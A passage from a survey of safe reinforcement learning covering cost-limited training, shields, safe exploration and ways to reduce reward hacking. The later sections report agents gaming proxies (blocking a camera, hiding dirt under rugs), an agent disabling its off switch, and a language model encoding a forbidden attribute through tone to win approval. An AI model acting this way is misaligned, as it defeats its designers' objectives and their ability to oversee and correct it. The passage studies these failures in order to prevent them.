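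During training, P3O exceeded the cost limit by more than any other method on every task except running in a circle. On the task where the humanoid has to obey a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself, but its final policy met the limit with a cost of 19. The ordinary Lagrangian method and PID control also exceeded the limit on that task during training and met it at the end. PID control is designed to reduce these violations, and it exceeded the limit by less than the ordinary method on every task where either one went over.

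Block pushing and running in a circle were the only tasks on which all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit on harm. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. Ray and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of standard methods that learn without a model of the environment or a memory of past experience. They see more promise in agents with either one.

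### Learning from images

Most CRAX agents receive exact measurements, such as joint positions and distances to hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them small camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. Even PPO without a limit failed on those five, so the limit was not the main obstacle. On the other three tasks, agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget, especially when the camera showed the robot from outside.

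An agent can learn to keep to a limit using only images, as the HASARD agents often did. One difference may be that a HASARD agent remembers earlier images, while a CRAX agent sees a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The five failures were also the tasks in which the robot has to coordinate joints. Better vision does help in Doom, where adding the distance to each point in the image raised the reward of an agent without a limit by 34 percent on level 2 of the cave task.

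### Is a limit on average cost really safety?

An agent can meet its budget and still do serious harm. The robot with two routes takes the one that costs 60 in three episodes out of ten, which may be acceptable if a cost of 60 means a few scratches, but not if it means an injured person. The robot would also meet the same budget by causing a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest.

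The methods also tend to use their whole budget. On the easiest level of CRAX's goal-reaching task, five methods ended with costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Designers should therefore set the budget to the amount of harm they will accept, and not expect the agent to stay well below it.

The cost function can be wrong too. One Safety Gym level has a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, so a robot that hits it every time may still count as perfectly safe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward function and into the cost function. They reply that designers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture, but did not test, that separating the two would make safety requirements easier to learn.

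A designer can answer the objection about averages more directly by limiting something other than the overall average. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average cost of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in each state. The table shows how some stricter limits apply to the two routes.

| Requirement | Share of episodes on route A | Average return |
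|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 30% | 23 |
| Cost above 25 in at most 10% of episodes | 10% | 21 |
| Average cost of at most 25 in the worst 10% of episodes | 3% | 20.3 |
| Cost never above 25 | 0% | 20 |

Here even the strictest rule loses the robot only 3 points, because it already knows a safe route. A robot that has to learn under a strict rule can lose many more. Sauté was designed to keep practically every episode within the budget, but in CRAX it did little better than training with no limit. On the goal-reaching task, its results depended on a single setting, the discount on the remaining budget. A discount of 0.95 gave a cost of about 100, while 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2 but left the reward slightly below zero.

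*HASARD* also tested a version with no tolerance for harm. Depending on the task, a violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty, such as losing all the weapons the agent has collected. The table shows the Lagrangian method's reward on level 1 under each rule.

| Task | Reward with a budget | Reward with zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying weapons | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Collecting items above lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
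| Collecting medical supplies | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Shooting near bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Climbing down the cave | 147.24 | 194.4 |
| Blowing up barrels | 21.49 | 0.03 |

The agent learned to do its task only in the cave, where it walked all the way down without a harmful fall. In the other five tasks, the penalties made it so cautious that it hardly tried, and it gave up before it had learned to do them safely. These tasks can be done safely, since their designers made sure that an agent can always avoid harm. The designers suggest starting with a high limit on harm and gradually lowering it to zero, but they have not tried this.

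## Can dangerous actions be ruled out before they are tried?

An agent can avoid a dangerous action it has never tried, but only if its designers know something about the environment in advance. They may have a model of how the environment works, a simulator for looking ahead, a starting point known to be safe, or a policy that does the task safely but not very well. If that knowledge is wrong, the safety guarantee usually fails.

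### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a component called a shield, placed between the agent and its environment. The shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces the unsafe ones. Designers compute the shield before training, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it must allow for everything that could happen in the real environment.

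Suppose a robot moves around this small board:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Ground | Ice | Ice | Ground |
| Bottom row | Ground | Ice | Ice | Water |

The robot's moves work as intended on the ground, but on ice it may slide one cell to the right, whatever it tries to do. The safety rule is that it must never enter the water.

To find the safe cells, we start with every cell except the water, then keep removing cells from which the robot can't be sure of staying in the set. We first remove the ice in column 3 of the bottom row, because the robot might slide from there into the water. We then remove the ice in column 2 of that row, because the robot might slide into column 3. This leaves five safe cells, including the ice in the top row, which leads only to the ground in column 4.

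The shield blocks the four moves that could take the robot out of these five cells: right from the bottom-left corner, and down from columns 2, 3 and 4 of the top row. The other 16 moves are still available. A check that looked only one step ahead would keep the robot from moving down into the water but would let it onto the ice in the bottom row, where it might be unable to stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game against the environment, which the agent wins by keeping to the rule. The safe cells are the states from which it can win whatever the environment does. The rule can also involve timing. In one of their examples, a tank holds 100 litres, and a valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Since those three seconds could add 6 litres, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank contains more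 than 93 litres.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or wait for its choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With replacement, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a blocked action. If the training program penalizes the blocked action, the agent may still choose it sometimes. If the program gives the blocked action the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

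In one experiment, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured areas in order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In another, a robot had to avoid a second robot circling a 15 × 9 grid. Each shield took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded robots kept to the rules and tended to learn faster, because each blocked action gave them something extra to learn from. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without affecting the agent's performance.

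These experiments did not test what happens when the model is wrong. The grid models were exact, and the Seaquest shield got its information directly from the simulator. Suppose the ice on the icy board could also carry the robot downwards, but the model left this out. The shield would let the robot onto the ice in the top row, and from there it could slide to the bottom row and into the water. After the first such slide, the shield would block nothing, because the method counts any event that the model excludes as a win for the agent.

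### Looking ahead in Atari games

A model of this kind is hard to write for an Atari game because the rules are embedded in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used the emulator itself to look ahead.

Giacobbe and colleagues first had to decide what safe play meant, and wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. In Assault, the player's gun must not overheat. In Double Dunk, the player must stay on the court, and in Freeway, a duck must avoid the cars. Losing a life counts as unsafe in every game that has lives. A program detected violations from the number of lives, the score or the colours of certain pixels. The researchers call their choice of properties highly subjective, and some measure skill more than safety, such as one for Bowling that treats anything less than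 a strike as unsafe.

They then tested seven agents trained with a total of five algorithms, including DQN and Rainbow. Each agent played each game from 30 starting points, which differed only in how long the game had run before the agent took over. Nothing else was random, so these runs covered everything that could happen in the test. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

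The agents managed this in 72 of 301 cases (24 percent). All seven satisfied 4 of the properties, and another 24 were satisfied by none of them. Every agent let the gun in Assault overheat, although pausing fire for a moment would have prevented this. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but a high score did not guarantee safety.

The shield works with agents that have already finished training. Before each move, it runs the emulator forward for a fixed number of steps, starting with the agent's preferred action. If something unsafe happens, it goes back and tries other actions. It then plays the agent's highest-ranked action that has a safe continuation.

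The number of steps has to be small. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead can mean checking

18⁵ = 1,889,568

sequences, and ten steps would give about 3.6 trillion. The search is usually much shorter, because it can stop as soon as it finds a safe sequence, and the agent's own choices are often safe.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested a five-step shield on DQN and on IQN, a later algorithm of the same family. With the shield, both agents satisfied every property that a player can satisfy by reacting within ten frames, including the one about overheating. But 26 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN failed in every run, with or without the shield. In Bowling, for example, the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. By the time the shield can detect the coming miss, the agent can no longer prevent it. When the shield finds no safe continuation,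 it lets the agent take the action it had already chosen.

This method needs an exact simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a program that reliably recognises unsafe states. Many Atari experiments also repeat some of the agent's actions at random, so a sequence that was safe in the look-ahead could turn out differently in the game. Even with a perfect simulator, the guarantee covers only the next few steps. On the icy board, a two-step look-ahead would let the robot step right from the bottom-left corner, because reaching the water would take three steps.

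### Expanding a safe area

Sometimes the designers know how an agent moves but not which places are dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) start the agent in a small area known to be safe. They assume that safety changes gradually from place to place, much as Liaw and Plaut assumed for rewards. The agent measures how safe its surroundings are and uses the measurements to decide how much further it can go.

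Each state s has a safety value, which must be at least h. If l(s′) is a pessimistic estimate of the value at a state s′, and the value changes by at most L per unit of distance d, then s is safe whenever

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose a rover drives along a row of cells one metre apart, with h = 0 and L = 1. At its starting cell it measures 2.5, with a margin of error of 0.5. The pessimistic estimate is 2, so the next two cells must be safe. The rover drives to the second of them and measures 1.5. The pessimistic estimate there is 1, so one more cell must be safe. The rover drives to that cell and measures 0.6, which is too low to show that the following cell is safe, even if the measurement is exact. The rover has to stop there, although the ground ahead may be safe.

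The agent must also be able to travel to the new state and back through safe states, much like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover. Among the safe states that might let it expand the known safe area, it visits the one it is most uncertain about.

Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a map of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25 to leave a margin. It explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. The rover soon got stuck when it was not required to be able to return, and without the safety limit it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

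The proof of safety did not cover this run, however. It requires wide margins of error, and Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ones because the wide ones would have made the rover very cautious. By their formula, the margin was about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, and a normally distributed value falls below that range about 8 percent of the time. The absence of accidents is therefore evidence about this map and these settings, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

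The guarantee also fails if L is too small. If safety in the example could really change by 2 per metre, the value two metres from the start could be as low as −2, and the rover would already have driven there. Safe places can also become dangerous. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, point out that the safe area may then shrink until the agent has no safe move left. Their method chooses actions to keep as many safe states as possible in the worst case.

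### Faster exploration on Mars terrain

A method can explore an area safely and still earn little reward there. In a test on another patch of Mars, Turchetta and colleagues' method collected only 34 percent of the reward of an agent that knew all the rewards and dangers in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduced a method that also seeks reward, and it collected more.

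Both methods estimate safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements makes it take about eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement affects only the averages for neighbouring cells, so each update takes the same time regardless of how many measurements came before it.

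They compared their method with Wachi and Sui's on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the grid.

| | Murali and colleagues | Wachi and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time to explore | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time to learn to earn reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

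The 1,979 in the first row can't be the number of different safe cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe. Murali and colleagues don't explain the figure, so their claim to have found nearly three times as many safe states is hard to interpret. The violation counts differ by one event.

The reduction in computing time is more convincing, because it follows from the design and also appeared on an artificial grid. But the new method needs more measurements to expand the safe area, and on a real rover the extra driving may matter more than ten seconds of computing.

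The designers still have to know how the agent moves, where it can safely start, how noisy its measurements are and how quickly safety can change. Murali and colleagues reused the value of L from their artificial grid in the Mars experiment. If neighbouring slopes differ by more than that value allows, the proof doesn't apply to that experiment, even though the rover had no accidents.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

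These methods keep a separate estimate for every state, which is impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on existing data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try other actions as long as the cautious policy could still take over without exceeding the limit on unsafe behavior.

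To predict costs, SOOPER trains several neural networks to imitate the environment. Where the networks disagree, it adds a penalty for uncertainty. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + predicted cost of this action followed by the cautious policy + penalty for uncertainty

and lets the agent go ahead only if the total is below the budget.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 12. For a familiar action, the predicted further cost is 8 and the penalty is 3. The total is 23, so the agent may take it. For an unfamiliar action, the predicted further cost is only 6, but the penalty is 9. The total is 27, so the cautious policy takes over. It should still be able to finish within the budget, because the previous action passed the same check.

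The agent also practises inside the learned model, where it can do no damage. A practice run ends when the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data the model lacks.

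Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies on five simulated tasks, including two from Safety Gym, then changed the physics and let the agents keep learning. SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout training on all five. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget.

They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Across five random seeds, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy by the end of training, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, though it comes from one small car on one task.

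A good starting policy also makes learning faster. On a Safety Gym task with a small goal, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with an agent whose only fallback was to brake. Both began with the same trained policy and stayed within the budget, but the agent that braked learned more slowly. Agents that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in the real environment from any state where it might have to take over, and that the learned model's margins of error are wide enough. If the cautious policy is unsafe, falling back on it may cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. If the margins are too narrow, the agent may switch to it too late. SOOPER tolerated some smaller errors in simulation, keeping to the budget when Wendl and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions by up to an eighth of their full range. Even when all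 the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only expected cost, as with other average-cost limits, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

### A lower bound on the probability of safety

For a robot that might fall over, the probability of avoiding unsafe states may be more useful than an average cost. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this probability with a barrier function. It gives each state a number B, which is never negative. B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state. If B rises by no more than c per step on average, then over T steps

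P(reaching an unsafe state) ≤ (η + cT) / ν

We can show this by treating each episode as if it ended as soon as it became unsafe. The average final value of B is then at most η + cT. Every unsafe episode ends with a value of at least ν, so the probability of an unsafe episode is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.1, ν = 1, c = 0.0002 and T = 1,000, this risk is at most 0.3, so the robot has at least a 70 percent chance of staying safe. If c were 0.001, the bound would be 1.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

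Their algorithm, KBSE, learns the barrier function while it trains the agent. The table shows the results on seven simulated tasks.

| Task | Training steps | Violations in training | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 64.3% |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 57.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 97.2% |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 95.8% |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 91.5% |
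| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 72.9% |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 87.2% |

In tests, the finished policies had no violations on five of the tasks, but they had some on the pendulum and the mountain car. On the ant task, KBSE also earned about four times the reward of the best comparison method. Despite its name, the algorithm allowed many violations during training. According to its pseudocode, it looks for a safer action only once the robot is in an unsafe state. Majumdar and colleagues don't report how many violations the comparison methods had during training, so it is unclear whether KBSE reduced harm at that stage.

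The paper's formula for c takes the smallest value over all states, but the theorem needs a value large enough for every state. This may be a misprint. If the program used the same formula, though, the real risks could be higher than the probabilities in the table.

KBSE doesn't need a model of the environment in advance, but its designers have to specify the unsafe states and choose a family of mathematical functions that can describe both the environment and the barrier. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that if the family is too limited, the guarantee applies only to the best approximation within it. A robot that behaves differently from that approximation could be less safe than the stated bound. Majumdar and colleagues have not tested the method on a real robot.

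## Which changes to the reward or the training reduce hacking?

Several changes reduce hacking in small tests. A designer can penalize side effects or a known exploit, keep the agent close to a trusted policy, stop rewarding it for distant outcomes, or add a moral signal to the score. Like potential-based shaping and early stopping, each of these works only if the designer can supply something in advance, such as a trusted policy or a description of the exploit. Researchers have not yet tested any of them on an unforeseen hack.

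### Penalties for side effects

A reward that covers only the task does not discourage the agent from damaging other things in its environment. Designers could penalize each kind of damage separately, but they would have to think of every kind. A general side-effect penalty instead lowers the reward when the agent's actions make future options unavailable.

In one of Leike and colleagues' grids, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an ordinary agent pushes it into the corner.

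Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the reward at each step, where

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline for comparison. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states.

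Suppose the agent can reach 100 states before it touches the box. Pushing the box right makes 10 of them unreachable, and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable. With β = 10, and counting each push once, the penalty is 1 point for pushing right and 6 points for pushing into the corner. The agent then takes the safe path if it is fewer than five steps longer.

A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, fails on this grid. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent pushes the box into the corner.

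The choice of baseline matters just as much. The most obvious baseline, the starting state, also penalizes changes the agent did not cause. In a second grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the starting state can no longer be reached. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt on their way to the goal, whereas an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

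Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a third grid, the agent gets 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. To account for delayed effects, the comparison also includes what would happen after either choice if the agent then did nothing. The table shows the results for each baseline when used with a version of relative reachability that gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

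| Baseline | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Never acting | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Not acting for one step | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Even the stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Because the penalty compares outcomes with that crash, it would ignore coffee that the driver spills in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that such a car might stop steering because that is the least disruptive option.

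The results on these grids are also better than a designer could expect, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty's weight, β, for each penalty on each grid and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who could measure that score would have little need for the penalty. The experiments show that a suitable weight exists, but they don't show how to find it without the hidden score.

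### From states to goals, and on to SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a small set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. In its simplest form, the agent's reward becomes

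R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of other goals, and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get on goal i. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves vases. The goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box grid.

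The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. It therefore penalizes disabling the off switch, which makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. A version that penalized only losses disabled the switch. The full method passed all five of the researchers' grids, but it used a perfect model of each grid to look ahead. A version without a model also disabled the switch, because it did not account for the delayed effect.

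Too large a penalty stops the agent from doing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all ability to pursue other goals. The 2019 version scales the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue those goals, so finishing earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does its task, a method that doesn't require the hidden score.

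Wainwright and Eckersley's game SafeLife is a much harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns are worth no points, but a careless agent easily destroys them, sometimes from far away, because disturbances spread.

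A separate score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to single out green cells in training, since the score is meant to test whether an agent avoids damage it was not specifically trained to avoid.

SafeLife has billions of states, so learning many random goals there would take too much experience. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore used only one random goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. A penalty then discouraged the agent from changing its ability to raise that number, even though nobody had chosen what the number should represent. The table compares the results with ordinary PPO.

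| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the first task only and then used them on the other three, so these results are better evidence than those from the small grids. But they tested the agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more levels. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

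They also tried penalizing every cell that differed from its starting value. This did less damage than their own method on the second and third tasks, where the surroundings stay still. On the fourth, where cells change by themselves, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. Like the agents that took the sushi, it was penalized for changes it hadn't caused.

These penalties affect what the agent eventually learns, so it can still do serious damage during training. They also address only the damage a hack does, so they miss hacks that do none. For example, relative reachability would not stop a boat from stepping on and off an arrow, because the boat can still go anywhere on the track.

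### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, is based on the idea that designers choose a proxy because it seems right for the behaviour they have in mind, and that it may stop being right when the agent behaves very differently. For example, if the proxy is average speed, an agent can raise it by stopping cars on a highway ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

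Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't compare every possible pair of policies. It also excludes rewards unrelated to the objective.

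The remedy is to maximize

J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures how far the agent's occupancy measure differs from that of the base policy. If μ gives the share of time that each policy spends on each pair of state and action, then

χ² = Σ μ_agent(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Dividing by the base policy's share makes the penalty larger for behaviour that is rare under that policy. If human drivers spend 1 percent of their time stopped on the ramp and the agent raises this to 50 percent, √χ² is about 4.9. If the drivers had already spent 25 percent of their time there, the same rise of 49 percentage points, to 74 percent, would give only 1.1.

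Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement in true return. With r for the correlation, D for √χ², and both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

If r = 0.8, D = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If D is 2 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. To use the bound, a designer has to estimate the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that is usually unavailable.

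Developers of language models commonly penalize differences in action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is unreliable over many steps, because small differences add up. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin at each dose than a trusted one takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general bound like theirs.

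They tested both kinds of penalty on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators and on the tomato grid. For the glucose simulator, they swapped the objectives, making health the true objective and cost the proxy. The table gives the median true return over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
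| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in every environment and improved on the base policy. On the tomato grid it beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward must not have found the best policy. In the epidemic simulator, however, the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. As with relative reachability, the researchers reported results for the penalty weight that gave the highest true return.

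Penalising an agent for moving away from an acceptable policy may also prevent it from learning a good one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether any penalty weight would favour the intended policy over both the trusted policy and the hack. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10 points, the intended policy earns 12 at a distance of 2 from the trusted one, and the hack earns 20 at a distance of 3. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the intended policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 1, and beats the hack only if λ is above 8, so no weight works.

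They checked this on four grids with ten runs each, using two measures of distance and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. On a grid where a switch makes worthless rocks give more reward than diamonds, no run had a suitable weight. At most three of the ten runs had one on the tomato grid, and between four and ten did on the grid with the absent supervisor. The check compared only three fixed policies and did not train an agent with the penalty, so it doesn't contradict the improvement that Laidlaw and colleagues found on the tomato grid. But it suggests that the penalty may lead to behaviour well below the best possible.

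Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, their method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's existing estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. On four grid environments and three simulated robots, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

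This method needs some initial experience without hacking. Without it, the agent hacked the reward like any other agent. On the tomato grid, the researchers also had to supply a model that tracked which plants were really wet. They acknowledge that the method would miss the loop in CoastRunners, because the agent would already value the targets it keeps hitting.

### Rewarding only the near future

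An agent has no reason to take the first step of a long hack if the payoff at the end never affects its training. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, builds on this. An ordinary agent learns from the reward for an action and from everything that follows. A MONA agent learns only from

reward for this action + approval of this action

An overseer gives the approval, judging how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer. The approval can prevent a hack that the overseer wouldn't recognize, provided the overseer sees no value in the steps that prepare it.

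In the grid with the boxes and the camera, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera's view first can earn points for both boxes. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. With that approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

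*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original project's published data on neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, agents hacked in 0 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a simple program had learned from examples. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run, so it is unclear whether learned approval would work with enough training.

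Even with good approval, the agent gives up any strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and advised closer monitoring instead.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The bucket in the tomato grid gives its reward immediately, so an agent standing next to it needs no foresight to step in. Hacking can also return if the approval depends on actual outcomes. In another experiment, a language model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on it. When the approval was based on the decision of a fixed copy of the model, the first model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary.

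### Putting a cost on the hack

If designers know what the proxy leaves out, they can count it as a cost. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this on a 25-cell board with four patches of dirt and a bin. A robot can either vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts the cells that look clean, while the true objective counts deliveries to the bin.

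The robot trained on the proxy covered dirt and delivered none. Osei then took 2 points off the training reward for each patch the robot covered, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The robot trained with these penalties covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei proved that in this environment

increase in proxy = deliveries + cost

since every patch that no longer looks dirty is either in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's hands. A hard limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the proxy's increase by at most K. Osei did not train a robot under such a limit.

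In the same equation, subtracting the cost from the proxy's increase gives the number of deliveries, so the designer had to put into the cost exactly the information that the proxy lacked. Osei wrote the cost for two known exploits. If the robot could also block the sensor, the proxy would rise but the cost would not, and the guarantee would fail. The method can repair a reward once someone has found its faults.

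Removing the incentive to hack taught the robot the task only when half of each training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without hacking. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the original robot's level.

At least one of the remaining failures went beyond harmless inefficiency. Osei says the final policy abandoned no dirt, but it had a cost of 1 without covering anything. By the definition of the cost, the robot must have ended the episode still holding one patch. The experiment used only one layout, so it doesn't show whether the robot would clean properly in another room.

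### Adding a moral signal to the score

Text-adventure games often award points for lying, stealing or killing when these advance the story. According to *Persona Dynamics* (2025), an earlier agent called GALAD used Delphi, a language model trained to make moral judgements, to avoid harmful actions.

The simplest version of the idea subtracts points when a judge identifies an act as harmful. As with any fixed penalty, the agent will still do harm when the reward for it is high enough. It also has an incentive to find harmful acts that the judge doesn't recognize.

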